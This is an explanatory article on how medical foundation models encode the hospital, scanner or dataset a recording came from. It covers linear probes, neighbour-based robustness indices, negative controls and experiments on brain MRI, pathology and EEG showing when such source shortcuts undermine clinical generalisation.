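# How medical foundation models learn where data came from, and why this threatens clinical generalisation

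## What is a dataset-source shortcut?

A classifier takes a dataset-source shortcut when it uses a medical recording's source to predict a diagnosis. The source may be a hospital, a device, a scanning protocol or the public dataset the researchers got the recording from. If one hospital in a collection sees mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones, a classifier that recognises the hospital can guess the diagnosis quite well, but it will go wrong when used elsewhere. The problem is older than today's medical AI, but it matters more now because many diagnostic tools share the same few large networks, called foundation models, and a weakness in one network can affect every tool that depends on it.

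### Foundation models and embeddings

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally without human labels, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It also noted that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model.

Google's *Path Foundation*, a research model for tissue slides, is one such network. It converts a square patch of a digitised slide, 224 by 224 pixels, into 384 numbers, called the patch's embedding. The patch itself holds about 150,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so the embedding leaves out most of the detail. Pretraining determines which details it keeps. Google trained the network on 60 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour slides, with no diagnoses attached.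 This training is self-supervised, which means its targets come from the images themselves. Roughly, the network receives two altered views of one patch, one with parts blanked out, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until both views give similar outputs. Patches that look alike end up with embeddings that lie close together, but nothing in the training specifies which similarities matter to a pathologist.

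A hospital that wants a tumour detector can then skip most of the work. As Steiner and Pilgrim (2024) explain in *Health-specific embedding tools for dermatology and pathology*, its staff run their own labelled images through the model, which turns pairs of image and label into pairs of embedding and label. They then fit a linear classifier to those pairs. For an embedding with entries e₁ to e₃₈₄, a common choice computes

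p(tumour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₃₈₄e₃₈₄ + b)))

Fitting it means choosing 385 numbers, the weights w and the offset b, which takes only a modest set of labelled images and an ordinary computer. The foundation model's millions of weights do not change, so people call it a frozen encoder. The alternative is to retrain part or all of the encoder. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking between frozen and retrained models.

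The fitting procedure is designed only to match the labels in the training set, so it can give weight to any pattern in the 384 numbers that helps, whether the pattern comes from the tumour or from the laboratory that stained the slide.

### What differs between sources

Steiner and Pilgrim note that cutting, fixing and staining tissue can change its appearance dramatically, so slides vary even before they are scanned. Google's pretraining included steps to make the model's features less dependent on stain, as well as images altered to mimic differences in scanning. Google still warns that the model may not generalise well to scanner manufacturers absent from its training data.

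In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, sites differ in scanner make, magnetic field strength, scan settings and image reconstruction software (Rahbar, 2026, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*). X-ray images may carry letter tags in a corner, and vendors apply their own noise reduction. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's through electrodes on the chest and limbs. For both, laboratories use different electrode numbers and positions, sampling rates and filters. Mains electricity also causes interference at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America, and a filter that removes it leaves a gap at that frequency.

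Datasets also differ in how their image files are prepared. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, worked with four popular public collections of chest X-rays. Two came as PNG files, and image sizes differed between collections. Dack and Dai had to convert all the images to one format with one compression setting and resize them before they could compare anything else.

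Sources differ not only in equipment and processing but also in their patients' age, sex, severity of illness and reasons for referral. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes patient-level influences, such as sex and anatomy, from environment-level ones, such as tags, noise and scanner settings. The two are hard to separate in data because the hospital label reflects both. One way to separate them is to send the same people to several sites. Rahbar cites an earlier brain-imaging project that did this and found that differences in equipment and differences in recruitment were each comparable in size to the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

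"Source" can mean at least three things: the hospital or research centre (site identity), the machine (device identity), or the named collection in which the recording circulates (dataset identity). These are usually hard to separate in public data. ADHD-200, a collection of brain scans for research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, comes from several centres, and only one of them, KKI, used a 3-tesla Philips scanner. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) shows that the KKI scans are separate from the rest in embedding space. This separation alone doesn't show whether the cause is the scanner, the hospital's routines or its patients.

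Dataset names identify the source of a scan even less precisely. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) pooled about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates. Some datasets hold scans from a single centre and others from dozens, and the same liver scans circulate under two names. A model that can tell two datasets apart may therefore have learned a difference between hospitals, or only a difference in how the files were saved.

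### Source signal and clinical signal

The source signal is any information in a recording or its embedding that can be used to predict the recording's source. The clinical signal is the information that reflects the patient's condition. Both can predict a diagnosis, but the source signal does so only as long as sick patients keep coming from the same sources as before, while the clinical signal does so wherever the disease looks the same.

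A source shortcut is a classifier's use of a correlation between source and label that arises from how the data were collected. The correlation itself is a form of confounding, and it can exist in the data without any classifier exploiting it. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that source and medical signals partly overlap. A scanner or hospital may be associated with image artefacts, but also with disease severity or how patients reached the clinic, and some of that is real medical information.

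### Two hospitals, and then a third

Suppose researchers pool data from 1,000 patients at hospital A, 800 of whom have a disease, and 1,000 patients at hospital B, 100 of whom have it. In the extreme case where a classifier's only input is the hospital, its best rule is to label everyone at A sick and everyone at B healthy.

| | Sick | Healthy | Classifier's answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
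| Hospital A | 800 | 200 | sick | 800 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 | healthy | 900 |
| Both | 900 | 1,100 | | 1,700 |

It is right for 1,700 of 2,000 patients, or 85%, without any information about a single patient's body.

Plain accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when one class is much larger than the other, so researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Balanced accuracy doesn't help here, because the classifier correctly labels 800 of the 900 sick cases (89%) and 900 of the 1,100 healthy ones (82%), which again averages to 85%.

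The other usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's developer documentation gives the most useful reading of it: the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a tie counts as half. There are 900 × 1,100 = 990,000 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

- In 800 × 900 = 720,000 pairs the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and the ranking is right.
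- In 100 × 200 = 20,000 pairs it is the other way round, and the ranking is wrong.
- In the remaining 250,000 pairs both patients are at the same hospital and get the same score.

The pooled AUROC is (720,000 + 125,000) / 990,000, or about 0.85. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the classifier cannot help a doctor at A identify which of today's patients are ill.

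If the researchers hold out a random fifth of the pooled patients as a test set, accuracy will again be close to 85%, because the test patients come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. The problem appears only when the classifier is used at a third hospital, C. Suppose C has 1,000 patients, 300 of them sick. The classifier was not trained on scans from C, so its output depends on whether they look more like A's or B's. If they look like A's, it labels everyone sick and is right 30% of the time. If they look like B's, it labels everyone healthy and is right 70% of the time, but it misses all 300 sick patients. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

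Performance can fall below chance. If C owns two scanners, and its sick patients mostly go through the one that resembles B's, the ranking reverses and sick patients tend to score lower than healthy ones. Juodelyte and colleagues deliberately produced such a reversal by putting a small tag on images with lung lesions during training and on images without them at test time. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the AUROC on chest CT scans fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the link between tag and label in training grew stronger.

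Real classifiers combine the hospital signal with the evidence in the scan rather than relying on the hospital alone. For a patient from the pool, the best estimate multiplies the odds of disease at that hospital (4 to 1 at A, 1 to 9 at B) by the evidence in the scan. Suppose a scan has features three times as common in healthy people as in sick ones. At A the odds are 4 × 1/3, a probability of 57%. At B they are 1/9 × 1/3, a probability of under 4%. Both numbers are correct for the pool, so training rewards a classifier for producing them. If C's scans resemble A's, the same classifier also returns 57% there and favours a diagnosis of disease, although the correct probability at C is 12.5% (odds of 3/7 × 1/3) and the patient is probably healthy.

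Many studies lack a confirmed check at a hospital like C. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation, meaning a test on data from somewhere else, in only 173 of the 705 studies they examined.

### From "Name That Dataset" to shortcut learning

Computer vision researchers encountered the problem first, in everyday photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) invented a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player guesses which of twelve well-known research collections an image came from. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each collection. It guessed correctly 39% of the time, against a chance level of 8%, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. To test whether this was only because some collections favour streets and others landscapes, they repeated the game using only cropped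 images of cars from five collections. The classifier still scored 61%, against a chance level of 20%. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and another contained many racing cars.

In their second experiment, they measured the consequences by training car classifiers on one collection and testing them on the others. Average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks cars above non-cars, fell from 53.4% on the training collection to 27.5% on the others.

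*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this failure with many similar ones under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners, so the network could separate them by either shape or position. It learns to use position. As a result, it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but performs at chance when the positions change. The paper's real cases include a network that recognises cows only on grass and a pneumonia detector from 2018 that had learned to identify hospitals.

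Networks can still identify which dataset an image came from, even when the datasets are bigger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested this with three huge image collections from the web and reached 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. In a variant very close to the medical setting, they pretrained a network without labels showing which collection each image came from, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier still identified the right collection about 78% of the time. As a check, they split a single collection at random into pretend datasets, and the task became intractable, as expected when there is no real difference between them. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on medical images. Dack and Dai used chest X-rays, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports a test on 15 public brain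 MRI datasets.

### Readable, used, and cause of failure

Torralba and Efros showed that a classifier can recognise which dataset an image came from, and that car classifiers perform badly on datasets they weren't trained on. Neither experiment tested whether the car classifiers failed because they relied on the datasets' signatures. It is easy to assume such a causal link when reading the medical literature, so three claims need to be kept separate.

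The weakest claim is that a classifier can be trained to identify the hospital or scanner from the embeddings. We can infer little from this about any diagnostic tool. If hospitals A and B had both had 450 sick patients in every 1,000, their scans could have been just as easy to tell apart, but knowing the hospital would not have improved diagnosis.

Phuntsho and colleagues stress the difference between encoding a cue and relying on it. Showing that a diagnostic classifier relies on the source takes stronger evidence than showing that it encodes the source. Researchers can test for reliance by changing the source while keeping the patient the same, for instance by digitising one slide on two scanners, and checking whether the predicted diagnosis changes. They can also test for it by breaking the link between source and label in the training data.

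Showing that a classifier uses a dataset-source shortcut does not establish that the shortcut makes it fail at a new hospital, which is the claim that matters most to patients. If the new hospital had the same scanner and the same share of sick patients as a training hospital, the shortcut would still help there. Classifiers also fail for other reasons: the disease may look different in the new patients, their doctors may diagnose it by different criteria, or a poorer scanner may blur the lesion. The amount of accuracy lost may also be unrelated to how easily the scanner can be identified. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift? (2026)* examines 11 frozen encoders on blood-cell images and reports that a linear classifier could identify the scanner from every encoder's embeddings with at least 99% accuracy. The encoders still differed in how much accuracy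 they lost on new datasets, and the correlation between that loss and how accurately the scanner could be identified was −0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the scanner was almost perfectly identifiable from all 11 encoders, this measure could hardly have shown which ones would lose more accuracy.

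## How is source identity read from an embedding, and does pretraining put it there?

Researchers usually read the source from an embedding with a linear probe, which works like the tumour detector described earlier but has hospitals or scanners as labels instead of diagnoses. High scores are common but easy to misread, because a probe may succeed either through something the model learned in pretraining or because signs of the hospital are obvious enough in the recording to detect without the pretrained model.

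### The linear probe, step by step

Take brain scans from six hospitals. The researcher runs each scan through the frozen encoder and rescales every entry of the embedding to the same average and spread. Some of the patients then go into a training set and the rest into a test set. For each hospital s, the probe adds up the embedding's entries using that hospital's own weights, which gives a number zₛ. It converts the six numbers into probabilities:

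p(hospital s) = exp(zₛ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₆))

Training adjusts the probe's weights to maximise the probability it gives to the training patients' true hospitals. For each test scan, the probe predicts the hospital with the highest probability, and its balanced accuracy on the test set measures decodability.

The training and test sets must not share patients, because all of one patient's recordings normally carry the same source label. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can get the hospital right by recognising the patient. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that individual identity dominates the frozen embeddings of EEG models, and that the encoders make it linearly separable within their first few blocks of layers. If a researcher cut EEG recordings into four-second pieces and divided them randomly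 between the two sets, the probe's accuracy would partly reflect how well it recognises people. Published data do not always allow a split by patient. CAUEEG, a collection from a hospital in Seoul, holds 1,379 recordings from 1,155 patients but has no patient identifiers, so Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, had to split it by recording.

Researchers can also take an embedding from any layer of a deep network. Picking the layer with the best test score inflates the result. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured this inflation on six EEG models. It averaged 0.034, and in 9 of 36 cases it reversed the apparent gap between the best layer and the final output. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids the problem.

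Balanced accuracy means little without the chance level, which is 1/K for K sources. Rahbar therefore reports a corrected score:

score = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))

With six sites, chance is 1/6, or 0.167. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.917 is 0.75 above chance out of a possible 0.833, so its score is 0.90. This correction for chance matters most when comparing targets with different numbers of categories. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 gives a score of 0.52 for six sites but only 0.20 for sex, where chance is 0.50. Comparisons between such targets remain rough even after the correction, so it is safer to compare scores for the same target across models.

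### Counting neighbours

A probe can detect the source even if that information occupies a small part of the embedding and has little effect on the rest. Counting neighbours better shows how much the source organises the whole embedding space. For a given tissue patch, the researcher finds the k patches with the closest embeddings, then counts how many show the same cancer type and how many come from the same medical centre.

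de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned these counts into a robustness index:

R = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

The index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type as a patch by the number from the same centre. Both counts are totals over the 50 nearest neighbours (k = 50) of every patch in the dataset, where the angle between two embeddings determines how close they are. If, on average, 36 of a patch's 50 neighbours show the same cancer type and 45 come from the same centre, the index is 36/45 = 0.80, so the centre dominates. Biology dominates when the index is above 1. The index has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as same-centre neighbours become rarer. Of ten pathology models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a value of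 1.2.

An embedding that contains no information can also score 1. The 2,000 patches in this test came from 20 combinations of five cancer types and five centres, with 100 patches in each. Two patches picked at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. Random embeddings would therefore score about 1.0, which is at least as good as nine of the ten models. De Jong and colleagues accordingly argue that a model's value depends on both how well it captures biology and how little it responds to the centre.

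The index has since changed while keeping its name. Kömen and colleagues made a new version the main metric of PathoROB, a public benchmark that spans 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). As Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain, this version uses only two kinds of neighbour: those with the same biology from another centre (SO) and those with other biology from the same centre (OS). Neighbours that match the patch in both respects, or in neither, drop out. The index is

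RI = SO / (SO + OS)

It runs from 0 to 1, and biology and centre balance at 0.5.

The two scales can give very different numbers for the same neighbourhood. If 36 of 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 45 share the centre, at least 31 must share both. If exactly 31 do, 5 share only the cancer type and 14 share only the centre, so the PathoROB index is 5/19, or 0.26. If all 36 same-type neighbours also come from the same centre, the index is 0. Such a neighbourhood therefore scores 0.80 on the older scale but between 0 and 0.26 on the newer one, where 0.80 would mean that biology clearly dominates.

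The number of neighbours, k, also varies. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) applies the older formula with k = 25. Grisi and colleagues used k = 11, 61 and 71 on three datasets for the newer index. Values from two papers are comparable only if the formula, k and the dataset match.

Grisi and colleagues also found that the newer index can depend on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, most patches' nearest neighbours match them in both biology and centre. The index excludes such neighbours, so only 10 to 46% of patches contributed to it, depending on the model. Their alternative, CRoMa, compares two distances for each patch: the distance to the nearest patches with the same biology from other centres, and the distance to the nearest patches with different biology from the same centre. Every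 patch gets a value between −1 and 1, so researchers can see which patches are vulnerable.

However, the new measure, CRoMa, added little for ranking whole models. Across 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon, a probe's accuracy at identifying the centre almost perfectly predicted the models' ranking by CRoMa (rank correlation −0.94) and by the PathoROB index (−0.95). This agreement partly follows from the method, because the probe here was a vote among each patch's nearest neighbours.

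### Negative controls

A negative control repeats a measurement with the supposed cause taken away. If the result stays the same, the supposed cause was not needed.

To test whether pretraining matters, a researcher can run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same architecture but random weights. The untrained copy is still a fixed function of its input, so two scans that differ in brightness or graininess produce different outputs, and a probe that combines hundreds of outputs can often detect the difference. If the untrained copy scores as well as the pretrained model, the score is not evidence that pretraining contributed anything. The same control applies to clinical targets and other tasks. Jeon and colleagues found that random weights matched or beat pretrained ones for half of their EEG models on sleep and emotion tasks.

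A second control trains the probe without the network, on the recording itself (usually shrunk) or on a few simple statistics computed from it. A high score shows that the attribute was already easy to read from the input. A low score is harder to interpret, since raw pixels may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

Shuffling the labels tests the probe and the data split, not the model. The researcher randomly reassigns the source labels among patients, then refits and retests the probe. Its score should fall to chance. This check matters most for large embeddings. REVE, one of the five EEG models that Zare tested, produces 38,912 numbers per recording in one configuration, while the two datasets supplied only 1,275 cases. With so many more numbers than cases, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly in the training set. Such a fit should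 fail on new patients, unless the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. Zare's probes identified the dataset with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five models, and with shuffled labels the averages fell to between 0.488 and 0.506.

Repeated shuffles also give a significance level. If none of 100 shuffled scores reaches the real one, p = (0 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.01. All segments from one patient must receive the same new label, or the shuffle will hide any leak between the training and test sets. However, this control doesn't detect source shortcuts. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the hospital as well as with the disease, so a classifier that relies only on the hospital also falls to chance.

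A random projection multiplies the recording by a matrix of random numbers to produce a list of a chosen length. It uses no training and no layered network, so comparing against it tests whether simple mixing of the signal would have been enough. In Zare's test of seizure detection, a random projection of the signal reached an AUROC of 0.505, an untrained REVE 0.691 and the pretrained REVE 0.793. The architecture and the pretraining each seem to have contributed in that task. In studies that delete the source signal from embeddings, "random projection" instead means deleting an equal number of random directions, to check that the effect does not come merely from having fewer dimensions.

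### Rahbar's test on brain scans

Rahbar applied the first two of these controls to brain MRI in August 2026. The study used scans from two autism research collections, with 546 people at six sites from ABIDE-I and 989 people at 15 sites from ABIDE-II. The main comparison used only six of the ABIDE-II sites, none of which is in the ABIDE-I set. Rahbar kept preprocessing to a minimum, as a typical user might, and did not remove the skull from the images or align the heads.

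Rahbar compared three SwinUNETR encoders that differed only in their weights. Two were pretrained without labels, one on about 41,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank and the other on CT scans. The third had random weights. Each encoder has five stages, and averaging a stage's output over the whole volume gives an embedding, which has 48 numbers at the first stage and 768 at the last. Rahbar trained a probe on 70% of the people, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the scores over 50 random splits.

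| Site score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | ABIDE-I, first stage | ABIDE-I, last stage | ABIDE-II, first stage | ABIDE-II, last stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Untrained | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Sex, autism diagnosis and age all scored far below site. Rahbar used the same corrected score for sex and diagnosis, and R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains, for age. The highest score for any of the three on ABIDE-I, at any stage of any model, was 0.41. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the site scores by no more than 0.02, so the linear probe missed little.

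The untrained encoder matched the pretrained ones. Across 200 further splits of ABIDE-I, it scored 0.007 and 0.018 higher on average, and a statistical test showed the models were equivalent to within 0.05. Untrained networks with two other architectures also averaged above 0.9, each across three sets of random weights.

Rahbar then dropped the encoder and shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Each voxel covers a cube roughly 14 millimetres wide, which leaves very little anatomy. A probe on these values still identified the site with a score of 0.95, but it scored only 0.33 for sex and reached an R² of 0.07 for age. Scans this small retain mostly coarse features: overall brightness, contrast between regions, and the position of the head in the frame. Head position may have helped the probe identify the site, because the heads were not aligned.

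The site scores in the deep stages kept at least 95% of their value after Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings. The probe was therefore probably not just recognising differences in these traits between the patients each site had recruited. Other differences between the groups, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute, and we cannot rule them out with ABIDE because it has no scans of the same person at several sites. Low image resolution also does not seem to explain the gap between the site and clinical scores. Blurred anatomy would lower the clinical scores, but raising the number of voxels 4.6-fold lifted the best clinical or demographic value only from 0.41 to 0.43 and left the site scores in the deep stages between 0.93 and 0.95.

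On a single split, pretraining seemed to improve the prediction of clinical targets, but most of this advantage disappeared when results were averaged over 50 splits. Rahbar compared each pretrained model with the untrained one on sex, age and diagnosis at all five stages, making 30 comparisons in total. On the single split, pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five of them. The largest gap was for diagnosis, 0.241 against 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank from 0.157 to 0.023. Only one comparison still favoured pretraining by at least 0.05, with overlapping intervals, while nine favoured the untrained model by as much. However, all the models predicted the clinical targets weakly, so this comparison may not have been able to detect a real benefit.

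Rahbar found a similar but not identical pattern in functional MRI (fMRI), which records brain activity over time. Rahbar computed the correlation between every pair of brain regions, and a probe trained on these correlations identified the site with a score of 0.81 and predicted age with an R² of 0.51. After one layer with random weights, the site score was still 0.65, but the probe could barely predict age. After five layers, the site score fell to 0.36. Random processing can therefore destroy some clinical or demographic information while preserving much of the source signal. Rahbar did not test a pretrained fMRI model.

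The experiment shows that the site can be read from these two encoders without pretraining. It is weaker evidence that pretraining never strengthens the signal. A heavily shrunken image already gives 0.95, which leaves almost no room for improvement at the last stage. The second stage left more room, but the results were mixed. On ABIDE-I, the CT-pretrained model scored 0.91, the untrained one 0.85 and the brain-pretrained one 0.83. The tests over many splits do not resolve this, because they measure variation between samples of the same people, and there were only two pretrained models.

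In these encoders, at least, the source signal comes with the scans, so it has to be removed deliberately. Cleaner training data might have prevented it if pretraining had created it. Rahbar's attempts to remove it did not harm simple classifiers but could ruin the outlining of brain structures.

### Can pretraining strengthen the source signal?

In one sense an encoder cannot add to the source signal. It computes the embedding from the recording alone, so whatever reveals the hospital must have been in the recording. In information theory this is the data processing inequality:

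I(source; embedding) ≤ I(source; recording)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The inequality does not restrict how easy that information is to read. Pretraining can turn a pattern that only a complicated classifier could extract from the pixels into one that a linear probe can detect. It can also increase or decrease how much of the difference between embeddings is due to source.

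*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) trained probes to identify which of 17 public brain MRI datasets a scan came from, with a chance level of 0.06. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 using embeddings from an untrained convolutional network, and 0.92 using 26 handcrafted numbers, such as brightness percentiles and the original voxel size. Six pretrained models ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, so most of the signal required no learning. The exception was 3DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes, which rose from 0.79 with random weights to 0.95 after pretraining. A vision transformer divides a scan into blocks and relates them to one another, and with random weights it evidently preserves less source information than an untrained convolutional network does. An untrained control therefore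 shows what pretraining added only if it has the same architecture as the pretrained model.

Evidence from other kinds of recording is suggestive but less well controlled. In tissue slides, Grisi and colleagues compared 20 pathology encoders with DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. A nearest-neighbour probe identified the medical centre from DINOv2-B's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 0.912. With the pathology encoders' embeddings, its accuracy ranged from 0.913 to 1.000 and was above 0.98 for eleven of them. Training on slides may have made these encoders more sensitive to stains and scanners. They may instead represent everything about a slide in more detail, since all 20 were also better than DINOv2-B at telling tumour from normal tissue. In fMRI, *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* reports that the site is easier to read from two models' embeddings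 than from handcrafted connectivity features, but it does not test untrained copies of the models, which would show whether pretraining is responsible.

The growth of a signal from layer to layer is weak evidence of learning. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* describes encoders as amplifying the identity of the person, which is a different attribute from the site. Even in Rahbar's untrained network, the site score rose from 0.68 at the first stage to 0.96 at the last. Part of this rise may occur because later stages are wider, which gives the probe more numbers to combine.

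Self-supervised pretraining can also be expected to keep the source signal, because its training targets come from the recording, and the source affects the whole recording. BrainLM, one of the two fMRI models in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, learned by masked autoencoding, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the signal. These parts come from the same scanner as the visible ones and have the same noise and smoothness, so a network that represents those properties can fill in the hidden parts more accurately. A small lesion affects few of the hidden values, so representing it improves accuracy less.

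The other fMRI model, SwiFT, was trained with a contrastive method. Such methods generally train a network to give similar embeddings to two pieces or altered versions of the same recording, and different embeddings to different recordings. Suppose a training batch holds 1,000 recordings, 100 from each of ten hospitals, and the network must find the partner of a given piece. Knowing the hospital cuts the candidates from 1,000 to 100. Identifying the right recording takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and the hospital provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 of them, so the network can get a third of the information it needs without using anything about the patient.

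Methods that only make two views of an image agree, like the one behind Google's Path Foundation, have no such matching task. But both views come from one slide, so a feature that depends on the stain will agree across them unless the alterations change the stain. Random changes of colour or contrast can make such a feature less useful to the network, but only for the properties that the designers thought to vary. Grisi and colleagues also argue, more generally, that self-supervised training favours whatever structure recurs in the data, and that technical artefacts recur as reliably as biology. This explains why a network would keep the source signal, but the signal's prominence depends on the model and the data, so researchers have to measure it with the controls.

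### What a high probe score leaves open

Even with all the controls in place, a source probe's success does not show what physically caused it. Zare's probe separated CAUEEG from ds004504, a public EEG dataset of people with two forms of dementia and healthy controls, with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. The two datasets differ in country, hospital, equipment and diagnoses, and Zare also processed them differently. For ds004504, Zare filtered out mains interference at 50 hertz and rescaled every recording to a common spread, while for CAUEEG the filter was at 60 hertz and there was no rescaling. A probe could in principle have told the datasets apart by Zare's filters. When Zare repeated the test for REVE with more similar inputs, the datasets remained separable, so neither mains frequency nor signal scale can be the whole explanation. The probe also separated ds004504 from a third dataset recorded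 in the United States. Zare concludes only that the embeddings reveal which dataset a recording belongs to, and does not attribute this to site, device or population.

A readable source also need not affect a diagnosis, as explained earlier, and for a linear classifier the reason is simple algebra. Let Δ be the difference between the average embeddings of hospitals A and B, and let w be the weights of a linear classifier for disease. Moving a scan from A's average position to B's changes the classifier's output, before its conversion to a probability, by

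w · Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

The hospitals can be easy to separate because Δ is large compared with the spread of scans within each hospital. But the shift leaves the diagnosis unchanged if the sum is zero, either because the classifier gives no weight to the entries in which the hospitals differ or because their contributions cancel. The source probe is fitted to hospital labels, so it contains no information about w.

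## When does a model use the source instead of the disease?

A diagnostic classifier is likely to rely on features that differ between sources when source and label are correlated in the training data, when the source is easier to detect than the disease, and when nothing in the training penalises the classifier for doing so.

### Correlation between source and label

Bayes' rule, which gave the estimates for hospitals A and B, shows why the correlation matters. For a patient from source s with scan x, the log odds of disease are

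log [P(sick | x, s) / P(healthy | x, s)] = log [p(x | sick, s) / p(x | healthy, s)] + log [P(sick | s) / P(healthy | s)]

The first term on the right is the evidence in the scan, and the second is the log odds of disease at that source. If every source has the same share of sick patients, the second term is the same for every patient, and the classifier's offset can absorb it. Training then doesn't reward identifying the source, even if doing so is easy. If the shares differ, a classifier that can identify the source makes fewer training errors by using it.

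Cramér's V expresses the strength of such a correlation on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1. For a sick and b healthy patients at one hospital, and c sick and d healthy at another, it is

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The pool from hospitals A and B described at the start has a V of 0.70.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, showed how much the correlation matters when readability stays the same. They studied the patient's age rather than the source, but the same reasoning applies. Their networks detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. In one training set, patients with and without effusion had similar ages. In the other, they dropped some of the older healthy patients and younger sick ones until the average ages were 11 years apart. They compared networks from which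 age could be predicted about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for networks trained on the balanced set and 47% for those trained on the biased one.

Wrong labels can create a correlation between source and label even when the disease is equally common at every source. Suppose one hospital misses many cases and records them as healthy. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) analyses two extreme cases. If the classifier can tell which group a patient belongs to, it learns a separate rule for each group and misses cases in the group with the wrong labels. If it can't, the errors degrade its performance for all groups. Real data fall between these extremes. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to recognise patient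 subgroups in medical images reached AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and the attribute.

### A source that is easier to read than the disease

Which features a network uses depends on both how reliably they indicate the label and how easily the network can extract them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated artificial data with two features, one of which indicated the label correctly 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, but they made it more available by scaling it up. With enough scaling, networks relied mainly on the less reliable feature, and deeper networks were more biased towards it. Similarly, in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one's colour predicted the label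 better.

This is bad news for medical images, where the source affects the whole recording and a lesion often only a small part.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested the role of difficulty more directly. They made each image by placing two small pictures one above the other. In training, either picture was enough to predict the label. At test time, they blanked out the top picture to see whether the network had learned to use the bottom one, which showed a coat or a dress. When the top picture had shown an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothing, the network scored 99% from the bottom picture alone. When it had shown a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier, the network scored 51%, about chance.

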